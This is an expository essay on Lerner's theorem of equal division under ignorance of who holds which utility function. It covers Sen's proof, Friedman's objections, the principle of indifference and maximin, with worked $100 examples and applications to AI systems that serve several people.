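# Combining people's preferences when an AI does not know whose preferences are whose

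## What it means not to know whose preferences are whose

Preference aggregation means combining the preferences of several people into a single ranking of the options open to the group. Economists and philosophers have studied it mostly for governments, committees and voters. Builders of AI systems now face the same task, because one system often acts for many people who want different things. Most theories of aggregation assume that the decision-maker knows which preferences belong to which person. In practice, a system may have good information about the preferences that occur in a population but no way to tell who has which.

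The economist Abba Lerner posed this problem about money in the 1940s. A planner has a fixed sum to divide and knows how much different kinds of people benefit from money, but does not know which person is of which kind. Lerner's theorem is that the planner should divide the sum equally if every assignment of kinds to people is equally likely. This theorem and the later ones based on it concern income, so applying them to an AI that distributes something else is an inference, and its strength depends on how closely that thing resembles money.

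### Utility and group welfare

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is for one person. One standard way to find these numbers uses gambles, which *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates with fruit. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and we assign 1 to bananas and 0 to coconuts. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that gives a banana with some probability and a coconut otherwise. If they are indifferent when the chance of a banana is 70 percent, a strawberry has utility 0.7. On this scale, the utility of any gamble is its expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary, like the numbers on a thermometer. The function still describes the same person if all its numbers are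 multiplied by the same positive constant, or if the same constant is added to each.

Machine-learning researchers call such a function a reward function and estimate it from data. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that people choose roughly in line with a hidden reward function. The system then looks for the function that best explains what people did, or which of two answers they judged better. In the most common model, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of c), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option.

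A utility function of money is concave if each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. With the square root function, for example, the first $25 brings a utility of 5, and the next $75 brings only 5 more. The function f(x) = x is a borderline case, since every dollar adds exactly one unit, but it is still concave. Formally, f is concave if f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) for any two amounts x and y and any λ between 0 and 1.

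A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one number for the group. The sum is the simplest. Another is the minimum, which counts only the worst-off person. Both are symmetric, meaning that they don't depend on who has which utility. If Ann and Bob swap utility levels, the group's number doesn't change.

### A hundred dollars and two people

*Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart 2021) gives a simple example. A planner has $100 to divide between two people. One has the utility function x and the other has √x, and group welfare is the sum of their utilities. The planner knows both functions but not which person has which.

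A matching is one way of assigning the known utility functions to the people. With n people and n functions, there are n! matchings (n × (n−1) × … × 1), which means 2 for two people and 3,628,800 for ten.

| Split (first person / second person) | First has x, second has √x | First has √x, second has x |
|---|---|---|
| $50 / $50 | 57.07 | 57.07 |
| $99.75 / $0.25 | 100.25 | 10.24 |

A planner who knew the first person had x should choose the lopsided split. Each dollar adds 1 to the utility of the person with x. When the person with √x has m dollars, more money adds utility at a rate of 1/(2√m) per dollar, which falls below 1 once m passes 25 cents. So that person gets 25 cents and the other gets the rest. If the planner doesn't know who has which utility function, the same split may give the larger share to the wrong person and produce a total utility of 10.24, while the even split produces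 57.07 in either case.

A planner can compare the two splits by their expected welfare, which is the group's welfare under each matching multiplied by the probability of that matching, then added up. Someone 75 percent sure that the first person has x would put the lopsided split at about 77.75, well above 57.07. Most of the dispute over Lerner's theorem is about where a planner with no information about who is who could get 75 percent or any other probability.

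### Three kinds of ignorance

Lerner's planner has the full list of utility functions but does not know which function belongs to whom. This is easily confused with having no reliable list, or with not knowing which member of the group one is.

Value learning, the attempt to work out what people want from their behaviour or judgments, begins without a list of the preferences they might have. Stewart uses the philosopher Isaac Levi's term "modal ignorance" for uncertainty about what the possibilities are, and points out that a longer list of candidate functions means more ways to match functions to people. More data does not always resolve this uncertainty. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues a goal and a person who wants the opposite and reliably chooses badly, and that favouring simpler explanations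 does not separate the two. In *Latent Preference Bandits*, Mwai, Carlsson and Johansson (2025) warn that there may be no small set of hidden types that accounts for everybody, although methods for personalizing a system often assume one.

Even if the list is in good order, the system does not know where on it to put a new user. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) learns from earlier users which user types there are, how common each one is and what each tends to prefer. It starts a newcomer off with those frequencies and revises them after every answer. The recommender in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) has some background data about a newcomer but does not know their hidden group, so its first guess averages over the groups. Both systems are better off than Lerner's planner, who has no frequencies tied to any feature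 of the two people and cannot ask them anything.

An assistant that serves several people at once can also mix them up. According to *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), errors about who said or wanted what become more frequent as users are added and conversations grow longer. Such an assistant might have 100 hours of computing time to divide between two teams. The assistant knows from past records that one team's work gains steadily from each extra hour and that the other's gains fade quickly, but both requests arrive through a shared login, so it can't tell which team is which. This is Lerner's problem with hours in place of dollars. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that answer to different people, includes a scenario in which agents from competing teams negotiate over job priorities on a shared cluster, but in that scenario everyone knows which agent belongs to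 which team.

Dividing computing time is nearly Lerner's problem. Hours come in a fixed total and divide finely, as money does, but their value need not be concave. Suppose two teams share 100 hours, and each has a job that takes 60 hours and is worthless unfinished. An even split completes neither job, while a 60/40 split completes one. Medical appointments fit even less well, since nobody can use half of one. An argument for equal division that relies on concave functions needs further work to cover these cases.

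Not knowing whose preferences are whose is different from not knowing which person one is. The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls considered the second kind of ignorance, each asking what arrangements someone would choose for a society without knowing which place in it would be theirs. Their chooser is a member of the group and could be any of its n people, whereas Lerner's planner is outside the group and faces n! possible matchings of preferences to people. Lerner's planner already has a social welfare function and wants to know how to divide the money. Harsanyi and Rawls assume ignorance in order to exclude self-interest, and use it to argue about which principles, and therefore which social welfare function, a society should adopt.

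Writers on AI have also used this thought experiment. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks what principles people would choose for governing the technology if they did not know who they were or what they believed. *Justice After Identity* (2026) proposes that a language model might come closer to Rawls's chooser than a human can, because it has no fixed material position to forget. The paper grants that a model may know descriptions of suffering without grasping what it is like to live through it. Neither use of the thought experiment helps the assistant with the shared login, which lacks a plain fact about its users.

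### When everyone receives the same thing

Not knowing who holds which utility function causes harm only when people receive different things. If a system picks one outcome o for the whole group, welfare is W(U₁(o), …, Uₙ(o)). Matching the functions to different people only reorders these n numbers, which doesn't change welfare if W is symmetric.

Ann and Bob share an assistant with a single setting for tone, formal or casual. One person's utility function gives formal 3 and casual 1, and the other's gives formal 0 and casual 4. Casual has the higher total, 5 to 3, regardless of who holds which function. The assistant doesn't need to know who holds which because the sum weights both people equally. If Ann's utility counted three times as much as Bob's, the assistant would need to know which function was hers. Formal would win 9 to 7 if she held the first, and casual would win 13 to 3 if she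 held the second.

People get "the same thing" only if their outcomes are the same in whatever respect the utility functions measure. A rule that serves requests in order of arrival applies to everybody, but it puts one user ahead of another, so it matters again which utility function belongs to which user. The even split of the $100 does count as a shared outcome because each person gets $50, so its row in the table shows the same number twice.

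A company that trains one model with one default behaviour is therefore in a better position than the assistant dividing computing time. The company needs to know which utility functions its users have and how many people have each, but not who has which. Anonymous preference data may not provide even this information.

### Comparing and adding utilities

Every total so far has added one person's utility to another's, which requires comparing utilities between people. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts with someone who has a spare concert ticket and wonders which friend would enjoy the concert most. This person is comparing differences, or how much each friend would gain. Comparing levels instead means asking which friend is better off. Adding utilities requires a common unit for differences but no common zero point, whereas looking after the worst-off person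 requires comparable levels. In 1932, the economist Lionel Robbins influentially denied that comparisons between people have any meaning. Harsanyi concedes that we often get them wrong, especially across cultures, but replies that a mistaken judgment can still be meaningful.

The usual argument for adding utilities is Harsanyi's aggregation theorem of 1955, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify as the standard technical case for aggregating preferences in AI alignment. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it with three premises. The first is that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the second is that the preferences of whoever judges for the group do too. The third is unanimity, which means that the group is indifferent between two options if everyone is, and prefers one of them if someone prefers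 it and nobody prefers the other. It follows that group welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ plus a constant, with positive weights.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a coin toss to show why individual preferences are added up. In one gamble, heads gives both Ann and Bob a fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In the other, heads gives only Ann the good fruit and tails gives it only to Bob. Each has an even chance of the good fruit in either gamble, so both are indifferent, and by unanimity the group must be too. The group therefore cannot have a preference about whether people do well together or at each other's expense. Anyone who has such a preference has a reason to reject one of the premises.

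The theorem does not cover people with different beliefs about the world. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) studies an AI with two such principals (people on whose behalf it acts) and finds that fixed weights serve both badly; a better policy shifts priority over time toward the one whose predictions come true. The gap that matters more here is that the theorem does not determine the weights. Even when people share the same beliefs, the weights depend on the arbitrary scale chosen for each person's preferences.

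In the $100 example, the best split depends on how each person's utility function is scaled. Multiplying √x by 20 doesn't change how its holder would choose between gambles, but a planner who knows whose function is whose should then give that person the entire $100. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) start from Harsanyi's theorem and add further axioms, including anonymity, which requires the ranking to depend on the preferences and not on who has them. One of their resulting rules sets each person's worst available option to 0 and best to 1, then adds. In the $100 example, this rule changes the functions to x/100 and √x/10, so a planner who knows whose function is whose should give $75 to the first person and $25 to the second. The person with √x should therefore get 25 cents, $25 or $100, depending on a choice of units that can't be settled by observing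 how that person gambles. In Stewart's version of the example, x and √x are stipulated to be in the same unit already.

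## Equal probabilities and the case for equal division

### Lerner's argument

Lerner set out the argument for equal incomes in a few pages of *The Economics of Control* (1944), a book about how a government should run a partly planned economy. Most of the book is about prices and production. Lerner's planner wants to maximize total satisfaction.

Lerner called any transfer between people with equal incomes a "blind shift". He assumed that the person receiving the money was as likely to benefit from it more than the person giving it up as to benefit less. The shift is therefore as likely to raise the total benefit as to lower it. But a loss would probably be larger than a gain, so the planner should leave incomes equal.

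We can check this on the earlier $100 example, where the utility functions are x and √x. Suppose we start from the even split and move $10 from the second person to the first. Total utility rises by about 9.25 if the first person's utility function is x, and falls by about 9.33 if it is √x. Moving $49.75 instead, which produces the lopsided split of $99.75 and $0.25, raises the total by about 43.18 in the first case and lowers it by about 46.83 in the second.

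The loss is larger because each person's utility function is concave. If both people had the same function, any move away from equality would lower the total, since the person giving up money would lose more than the person receiving it would gain. When the functions differ, the move might do better than this (if the money goes to the right person) or worse. These differences cancel out on average, leaving the loss from the case where the functions are the same.

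A little algebra makes the cancellation exact. Call the two functions f and g, and suppose the first person gets a dollars and the second gets b. Expected total utility is

½[f(a) + g(b)] + ½[g(a) + f(b)] = h(a) + h(b), where h = (f + g)/2.

The planner should therefore act as though both people had the same utility function h, the average of f and g. Since f and g are concave, h is concave too, so giving a dollar to the person who has less adds at least as much expected utility as giving it to the other.

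### Sen's version and its proof

Lerner made the argument in words, without mathematics, and economists disagreed for decades about whether it amounted to a proof. William Breit and William Culbertson offered a different proof, which Lerner rejected, and they rejected Lerner's. McManus, Walton and colleagues (1972), in *Distributional Equality and Aggregate Utility*, set out to supply the missing logical foundation. The following year Sen (1973), in *On Ignorance and Equal Distribution*, published a more general theorem, which Stewart states with four assumptions:

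1. The total amount of money is fixed.
2. Group welfare is an increasing, symmetric and concave function of people's utilities.
3. Each person's utility function is concave.
4. Each utility function is equally likely to belong to any of the people.

Under these assumptions, no division has higher expected welfare than the equal one.

The second assumption is the main advance on Lerner, who considered only the sum of utilities. A concave welfare function never gives a higher value to a more unequal spread of the same total utility. The sum meets this condition because it depends only on the total, and the minimum meets it too. Someone who rejects utilitarianism because it ignores how utility is spread can therefore still accept Sen's theorem.

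The proof compares an arbitrary division with the average of all its rearrangements. Suppose Ann gets $60, Bob gets $20 and Cara gets $10, and they have utility functions U₁, U₂ and U₃ in an unknown order.

**Step 1: list the money by utility function.** If Ann has U₁, Bob has U₂ and Cara has U₃, the list is (60, 20, 10). If Ann and Bob have each other's functions instead, it is (20, 60, 10). There are six matchings and so six lists, each containing the same three amounts in a different order. Write F for the welfare that a list produces:

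F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = W(U₁(x₁), U₂(x₂), U₃(x₃)).

Listing amounts by function instead of by person makes no difference to welfare, because W is symmetric.

**Step 2: average the lists.** Each of the three amounts comes first in two of the six lists, so the average first entry is (60 + 60 + 20 + 20 + 10 + 10)/6 = 30. The second and third entries also average 30, so the average of the six lists is (30, 30, 30), the equal division. With n people, each amount appears in each position in (n−1)! of the n! lists, so every entry averages to the total divided by n.

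**Step 3: show that F is concave.** Take any two lists x and y, and blend them with weights λ and 1−λ. Then

F(λx + (1−λ)y) ≥ W(λU(x) + (1−λ)U(y)) ≥ λF(x) + (1−λ)F(y),

where U(x) stands for the three utilities that list x produces. The first inequality holds because each utility function is concave, so the blended amount gives each person at least the blended utility, and W never falls when utilities rise. The second holds because W is concave.

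**Step 4: comparing the average with the equal division.** A concave function's value at the average of several points is at least the average of its values at those points (Jensen's inequality). So F(30, 30, 30), which is the welfare of the equal division under every matching, is at least the average of F over the six lists. That average is the expected welfare of giving Ann $60, Bob $20 and Cara $10 when every matching is equally likely.

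The theorem allows other divisions to tie with equal division. If welfare is the sum and the two people's functions are x and x/2, every division of $100 has an expected total of 75, because each extra dollar adds a constant amount under either function. When welfare is the sum, equal division is the only best choice if at least one of the functions is strictly concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

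The proof also doesn't require all n! matchings to be equally likely. Suppose the planner knows that Ann, Bob and Cara have the three functions in one of the orders U₁U₂U₃, U₂U₃U₁ or U₃U₁U₂, and considers these three equally likely. The other three orders then have probability zero, but the remaining lists still average to (30, 30, 30), and the rest of the proof still holds. The planner may know a good deal about which assignments occur together, provided that each person is equally likely to have each function. Critics have attacked even this weaker assumption as a conclusion drawn from ignorance. Sen proved a second theorem without it by comparing divisions under their least favourable matchings.

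### What the planner needs to know about the utility functions

A planner who knows who is who needs to know the scale of each function, as the earlier change from √x to 20√x showed. With equal probabilities, the scale makes no difference to which division is best:

| Split | Expected total with x and √x | Expected total with x and 20√x |
|---|---|---|
| $50 / $50 | 57.07 | 191.42 |
| $75 / $25 | 56.83 | 186.60 |
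| $99.75 / $0.25 | 55.24 | 154.87 |

The only fact the proof uses about the individual functions is that they are concave. A concave function remains concave when we multiply it by a positive number or add a constant, so equal division is still best after these changes. Lerner's planner doesn't need to know the list of functions either, although the earlier description of the problem suggested otherwise. Suppose there are several possible lists, and the functions on each are all concave and equally likely to belong to anyone. Equal division is best for every list, so it is best whatever probabilities the planner gives to the lists.

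The planner must have no reason to attach a scale to a particular person. If the planner suspects that Ann feels everything more intensely than Bob, the function with the larger scale is more likely to be hers, and the fourth assumption is false.

The economist James Meade (1945), in *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, called the proof "interesting and elegant" because it works even though we cannot directly compare different people's satisfactions. This is right if it means that the planner doesn't have to make the comparison, but the comparison must still be meaningful. If it is meaningless to ask whether Ann gains more from a dollar than Bob does, there is no total for the planner to maximize, and probabilities don't help. Milton Friedman (1947), in *Lerner on the Economics of Control*, put the meaningfulness of such comparisons first among the assumptions Lerner needed. The political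 scientist Benjamin Page (1979), in *Utilitarian Arguments for Equality*, argues that anyone who makes judgments about distributive justice must make this assumption, and that refusing to compare people amounts to accepting the status quo.

### Friedman's reconstruction

Friedman found Lerner's chapter "extremely interesting" but objected that Lerner appealed to "equal ignorance" where he needed a proper premise. Statisticians had recently faced a similar problem, and had replaced arguments from ignorance with arguments from definite claims about how the data arose. Friedman proposed to do the same here, replacing the claim about what the planner believes with a claim about the population: that income is statistically independent of the capacity to enjoy it. If we sorted people by how much they get out of money, incomes would then be spread in the same way within every group.

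In his proof, Friedman sorts the population into "satisfaction classes", each made up of people with identical utility functions. Nobody needs to know who is in which class. By independence, average income is the same in every class. Moving money between classes would break the independence, so only transfers within a class are allowed. Within a class, moving a dollar from a richer person to a poorer one raises total utility, because both have the same concave function. Total utility is therefore highest when everyone in a class has the same income. Since the classes have the same average, everyone then has the same income.

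For example, suppose two people have the utility function x and two have √x, where x is their money in dollars. In each pair, one person has $80 and the other has $20. Total utility can be calculated without any probabilities. It is 80 + 20 + √80 + √20, or about 113.42, and it would be about 114.14 if everyone had $50.

Suppose that both people whose utility is x have $80 and both people whose utility is √x have $20. Total utility is about 168.94, well above what equal incomes would produce. Friedman's proof doesn't cover this case because income now depends on capacity, and the proof shows only that equality is the best of the distributions in which the two are independent.

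Much depends on whether independence holds. A planner who divides income among a large population without any information about capacities will produce something close to it, because the planner can't match shares to differences they can't see. Independence can fail for market incomes, because people who care a great deal about money may work harder to get it. Independence is also less useful than Lerner's assumption for a small group. If two people have different utility functions, each class has one member, so equal average incomes across classes already means equal incomes. Friedman's reconstruction therefore helps more with a policy for a whole population than with a single decision about two people.

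Friedman also made explicit the assumption that each person's satisfaction depends only on their own income. Sen's theorem assumes this too, since each utility function takes only one person's money as its input. Meade complained that Lerner in effect treated each consumer's satisfaction as independent of everyone else's. Some people are envious when a neighbour shows off a diamond ring, but may enjoy a public figure's display. Envy of richer people would usually strengthen the case for equality, and enjoyment of their displays would weaken it, but either way the proof would need a different welfare function.

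### A hundred pleasure machines

After repairing the argument, Friedman used it against Lerner. Lerner wanted to justify equality as a means to the greatest total satisfaction, but the argument supports equality only while the planner doesn't know people's capacities for enjoyment. With full information, the same goal requires inequality whenever those capacities differ.

Friedman thought Lerner couldn't avoid this by pointing out that nobody can measure these capacities. Talk about capacities is empty unless there is some conceivable way to find out how much satisfaction different people get from money, and if there is one, we have to consider what would follow from using it. Friedman imagined a technique that revealed a hundred people in the United States to be enormously better "pleasure machines" than anyone else. To maximize total utility, each of them would need an income ten thousand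 times that of the best pleasure machine outside the hundred. Friedman doubted that Lerner would accept this, even if it didn't reduce the total income to be shared. If Lerner would refuse, he cares more about equality than about total satisfaction. Friedman credited the argument largely to the economist Henry Simons.

The difference in capacity can be less extreme than the difference in income. If each person's utility is a√x, where x is their income and a measures their capacity, total utility is highest when incomes are proportional to a². A person with a hundred times the capacity of another would get ten thousand times the income.

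An egalitarian can agree with Friedman. On this view, equality matters in its own right, so the hundred people have no claim to such incomes, and Lerner's theorem gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Page describes this as a pluralist position, in which equality and average utility both count and neither reduces to the other. But it leaves open what should be equal. Once the planner knows who is who, equalizing money and equalizing utility require different divisions. In the $100 example, giving $90.49 to the person with √x and $9.51 to the person with x leaves each with a utility of about 9.51. Someone who cares about equal utility would therefore abandon the even split as soon as they learned who was who. A utilitarian would too, but would move the money in the opposite direction.

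A utilitarian can also accept Friedman's description of the argument without embarrassment. *The Equality Objection*, an online article on utilitarianism, explains that utilitarians value equality for its benefits, largely because most goods bring less well-being the more of them a person already has. If some people benefited far more from money, and went on benefiting at very high incomes, the main reason for equal shares would be gone, and the utilitarian would have to say that the hundred people should get the money. Whether that conclusion is acceptable depends on how much weight we give to intuitions about a case so unlike any we know.

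Page gives several reasons to think the case is unlikely to come up. Earlier utilitarians often assumed, without much evidence, that rich people had finer sensibilities, and Page suspects that the assumption was convenient for them. Most people could learn to enjoy what money buys, given time and opportunity. Rewarding sensitivity would also encourage people to exaggerate it. Page therefore proposes that we presume everyone has the same utility function for total income unless there is strong evidence otherwise, with extra income as compensation in cases such as serious physical disability.

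These are good reasons to distrust a planner who claims to have found the pleasure machines, but they don't answer Friedman's question, because he stipulated that the measurement works. Page's presumption is also close to Lerner's assumption. When welfare is the sum, a planner who considers all matchings equally likely already acts as though everyone had the same average function, so the two approaches recommend the same division. But Lerner's planner would treat any evidence that Ann benefits more than Bob, however weak, as a reason to give her more, while Page would ignore it until it was strong.

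Page was writing about income, but the point about incentives plausibly also applies to an AI system that divides computing time. If the system gives more hours to users who seem to benefit more, users have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

### When equal sharing shrinks the total

The theorem assumes that the total to be shared stays the same however the planner divides it. Lerner knew that this is false of national income, because people who will receive the same income whatever they do have less reason to work, and concluded that the planner would have to compromise between equality and incentives. Friedman added that the problem is partly due to focusing on income. Incomes result from how the economy uses its resources, so changing them directly interferes with that use. Spending on education and taxing inheritances change the distribution of resources instead, and may do less damage.

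In the $100 example, the even split beats the lopsided one by 57.07 to 55.24 in expectation, but it loses if splitting evenly reduces the total by more than about $3.40. If the second function is 20√x instead of √x, the even split can reduce the total by almost $29 and still win. When the total is fixed, the planner doesn't need to know the scales, because equal division is best on all of them. When the totals differ, the planner has to weigh a more even split against a smaller total, and the scales matter because they determine how much each function's curvature counts.

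Thistle (2007), in *Generalized Probabilistic Egalitarianism*, extends Lerner's approach to comparisons of this kind. The original approach can compare only distributions with the same average income, and only when there are as many possible utility functions as people. Thistle relaxes both restrictions, along with the assumptions of utilitarian welfare, equal probabilities and a homogeneous population. The less the planner can measure people's utilities or compare them with one another, the more the planner needs to know about who has which function in order to evaluate expected welfare. Lerner's theorem is an unusually favourable case because a fixed total and equal probabilities let the planner find the best division while knowing very little about people's utilities or who has which function.

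### When utility functions are not concave

The third assumption, that everyone's utility function is concave, is hard to verify even for money. Page reports that attempts to measure the utility of money had had little success by 1979, and that there was no hard evidence about its shape. People buy insurance even when it costs more than they can expect to get back, which makes sense if losses hurt more than equal gains help. But people also gamble, which Page notes is a mystery if utility is concave throughout, unless they enjoy the gambling itself. Page also cites Friedman and Leonard Savage, who suggested in 1948 that each extra dollar may add more utility than the last over some range of incomes.

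The simplest case is a threshold, like that of the two teams with 60-hour jobs. With money, an example is two people who share $100 and each need a medicine that costs $60. Each has a utility of 0 below $60 and 1 from $60 upwards. Step 4 of the proof fails here because, although the lists (60, 40) and (40, 60) still average to (50, 50), welfare is 1 on each list and 0 at their average.

Equal division can fail in this way even when only one person has a threshold. Suppose one person gets a utility of 10 from $60 or more and nothing from less, while the other gets √x from $x. Splitting $100 evenly produces a total of 7.07, whichever person has the threshold. If the planner instead gives $60 to one person and $40 to the other, the total is 16.32 if the person with the threshold gets the $60, and 7.75 if not. The unequal split is better in both cases, so no belief about who is who could justify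 dividing the money evenly.

How much this matters depends on the amount available. If both people need $60, an even split of $120 gives each of them enough. An even split does worst when the total is at least $60 but less than $120, which is enough to help one person but not both. The planner then has to choose someone, and if the two are equally likely to have each utility function, expected welfare is the same whichever person the planner chooses. Tossing a coin would give them equal chances of getting the $60 without changing expected welfare.

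## What happens when equal probability is given up

### From ignorance to equal probabilities

Much of the criticism of Lerner's theorem is about the equal-probability assumption. Lerner said the planner is completely ignorant about who has which utility function, and concluded that every matching is equally likely. In 1950 the economist I. M. D. Little replied that "from complete ignorance nothing but complete ignorance can follow", and, as Stewart recounts, J. de V. Graaff made the same objection in 1957.

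A planner who has no idea whether Ann or Bob has the function x may have no opinion about how likely each matching is. Giving each matching a probability of one half is an opinion, because it implies that an even-odds bet on Ann having x is fair, and that in a thousand unrelated pairs like this one, the first person would have x in about five hundred. Knowing nothing about the pairs doesn't seem enough to support that prediction.

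Philosophers call the step from ignorance to equal probabilities the principle of indifference. Its main problem is that the probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities. If we toss two coins, we could list the outcomes as no heads, one head and two heads, and give each a probability of one third. We could also list the four sequences and give each a quarter, which makes the probability of exactly one head a half. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course notes, considers applying the principle only to the most finely divided list, but argues that no list is privileged in general. A quarter is the right probability for each sequence because of what we already know about coins.

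The same thing can happen with utility functions. Someone's utility might flatten quickly because they have savings or because they have cheap tastes, so the planner could list three possibilities: Ann has x, Ann has √x because of her savings, or Ann has √x because of her tastes. If these are equally likely, Ann has x with probability one third, and the planner in the $100 example should give her about 91 cents and Bob the rest.

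The best defence of equal probabilities appeals to symmetric evidence instead of ignorance. The list of three possibilities divides up Ann's reasons for having √x but not Bob's, although the planner knows nothing about Ann that isn't equally true of Bob. If the evidence stays the same when we swap their names, the probability that Ann has x should equal the probability that Bob has it. Exactly one of them has it, so each probability is one half. Dividing the cases more finely doesn't change this, provided we divide them in the same way for both people. In a larger group, the same reasoning makes everyone equally likely to have any given function, which is all the proof of Lerner's theorem requires.

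This deals with the problem about descriptions, but it doesn't fully answer Little and Graaff. Symmetry shows that if the planner assigns a single probability, it should be one half, but it doesn't show that the planner has to assign a single probability. A planner who says only that the probability is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 also treats Ann and Bob alike. According to Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Rawls held a similar view about choosing principles for a society. Rawls accepted that equal probabilities are reasonable in complete ignorance if we use probabilities at all, but objected to using probabilities without empirical evidence.

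Harsanyi says we can also read equal probability as a moral principle that gives everyone's interests the same weight. This reading makes sense for someone choosing a society without knowing their own place in it, because the probability of being a given person determines how much that person's interests count. It works less well for Lerner's planner, because a symmetric welfare function already counts everyone equally and the probabilities concern a fact about who has which function. Using evidence that Ann has x doesn't give her interests extra weight.

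Evidence can also easily stop being symmetric. If the assistant with the shared login notices that one team's requests mention deadlines more often, it has evidence that distinguishes that team from the other.

### How much the best division depends on the probability

Suppose the planner leans slightly towards one matching. In the $100 example, let p be the probability that the first person has x and the second has √x, and let a be the first person's share in dollars. Expected welfare is

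p[a + √(100−a)] + (1−p)[√a + (100−a)].

This is concave in a, so it is highest where its slope is zero:

2p − 1 = p/(2√(100−a)) − (1−p)/(2√a).

When p is 0.5, the left side is zero and a must be $50. The second column of the table shows the results for other values of p. The last two columns show the results for different pairs of functions, where p is the probability that the first person has the first function in the pair.

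| p | First person's best share: x and √x | 2√x and √x | x and 20√x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| 0.51 | $72.63 | $50.67 | $49.41 |
| 0.6 | $98.14 | $56.64 | $44.09 |
| 0.75 | $99.46 | $66.22 | $34.42 |
| 1 | $99.75 | $80.00 | $0.00 |

With x and √x, a shift of one percentage point moves more than $22. At $50, another dollar adds 1 to the utility of the person with x and only about 0.07 to that of the person with √x. If the first person is 2 percentage points more likely than the second to have x, a dollar is therefore worth about 0.0186 more in expectation when it goes to the first person. Moving money shrinks this advantage, but slowly, because x is a straight line and √x is already fairly flat at $50. Each dollar moved closes the gap by only about 0.0007, so the planner has to move roughly $26 to close it. (The exact figure is a little lower because √x curves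 more sharply at smaller amounts.)

The split is less sensitive to p when the two functions are 2√x and √x. Both flatten as x grows, and an extra dollar at $50 is worth only twice as much to one person as to the other. The best shares are in the ratio (1+p)² to (2−p)², so raising p from 0.5 to 0.51 moves 67 cents from the second person to the first. Even at p = 1, when the planner is certain who is who, the second person gets $20.

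When the probabilities are unequal, the scale of the functions matters again. If we multiply √x by 20, evidence that the first person's function is x becomes a reason to give that person less, as the last column shows. A planner who can't say whether the second function is √x or 20√x therefore can't say whether this evidence is a reason to give the first person more or less.

The best division can change a lot while expected welfare changes little. At p = 0.51, moving from the even split to $72.63 raises expected welfare only from 57.07 to 57.30. A planner who suspects that the probability is close to one half, but can't say exactly how close, loses little by dividing the money equally. At p = 0.6 the gain is larger, since the best division has an expected welfare of 64.41, but that division produces only 11.77 if the less likely matching is true.

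### Choosing by the worst matching

A planner who distrusts every probability can use a rule that doesn't need any. The economist Charles Manski has studied such rules for public policy for decades. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes "incredible certitude", the habit of deriving exact predictions from assumptions that researchers can't support. Manski's planner instead keeps every possibility that fits the evidence (in Lerner's problem, the possibilities are the matchings) and looks for a policy that does reasonably well across all of them.

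Maximin over matchings is one such rule. The planner finds the lowest group welfare each division could produce and chooses the division where that lowest value is highest. In the $100 example, the lowest welfare is 57.07 for the even split and 10.24 for the lopsided one.

McManus and colleagues proved that equal division is always a best choice by this rule, and so did Sen. Sen's version keeps the fixed total and the concave functions from the earlier theorem but replaces the equal-probability assumption with the assumptions that any person might have any of the functions and that no function falls without limit. McManus and colleagues concluded that Lerner's result did not need "the worrisome hypothesis of equal probability".

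The proof takes one more step than the proof of Lerner's theorem. Suppose again that Ann gets $60, Bob $20 and Cara $10, and that F gives the welfare produced by each of the six lists of amounts. We already know that

F(30, 30, 30) ≥ the average of F over the six lists.

An average is never lower than the lowest number in it, so

F(30, 30, 30) ≥ the lowest value of F over the six lists.

The right side is the worst result of the unequal division. The left side is the result of equal division under every matching, so it is also the worst result of equal division. The same argument applies to any other unequal division and any number of people.

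This result holds in some cases where Lerner's fails. Stewart's proof requires only that group welfare be quasi-concave, which means that a blend of two lists of utilities is at least as good as the worse of the two. Suppose we measure group welfare by the square of total utility. This ranks outcomes in the same order as the total, and it is quasi-concave but not concave. With the utility functions x and √x, the even split then has a welfare of about 3,257 under either matching. The lopsided split has about 10,050 under one matching and 105 under the other, an average of about 5,077. A planner who thinks the matchings equally likely should now choose the lopsided split, while a maximin planner should still divide the money evenly, because maximin depends only on the order of the outcomes and not on how far apart their welfare is.

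Maximin does not help when individual utility functions are not concave. *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes* (Tesfatsion, 1985) adds subsistence needs to the problem. Anyone who gets less than they need to survive has a utility of zero, and only what they receive beyond that amount adds utility. If the planner knows everyone's needs, can meet them all and must do so, the best division gives each person what they need and splits the rest equally. This division is best for expected welfare and, under some further technical conditions, for maximin.

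Without the requirement to keep everyone alive, both rules can recommend letting someone die. In Tesfatsion's example, two people share one unit of a resource. The first needs none of it to survive, and the second needs some fraction. Each gets a utility of 1 − e^(−x) from x units beyond their need. If the second person needs more than about 0.24 of the unit, total utility is highest when the first person receives everything. The two people have the same utility function, so there is no uncertainty about the matching, and maximin gives the same answer as maximizing expected welfare. Tesfatsion concludes that a right to subsistence has to be added as a separate principle, ahead of the welfare calculation.

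### The worst matching and the worst-off person

Rawls is well known for a different use of maximin, maximin over persons, which ranks outcomes for the group by the welfare of the worst-off member. Sen (1974) applies it to the division of a fixed cake, where it means choosing the division in which the worst-off person has the highest welfare. Maximin over matchings is instead a way of choosing when the planner doesn't know which outcome a division will produce.

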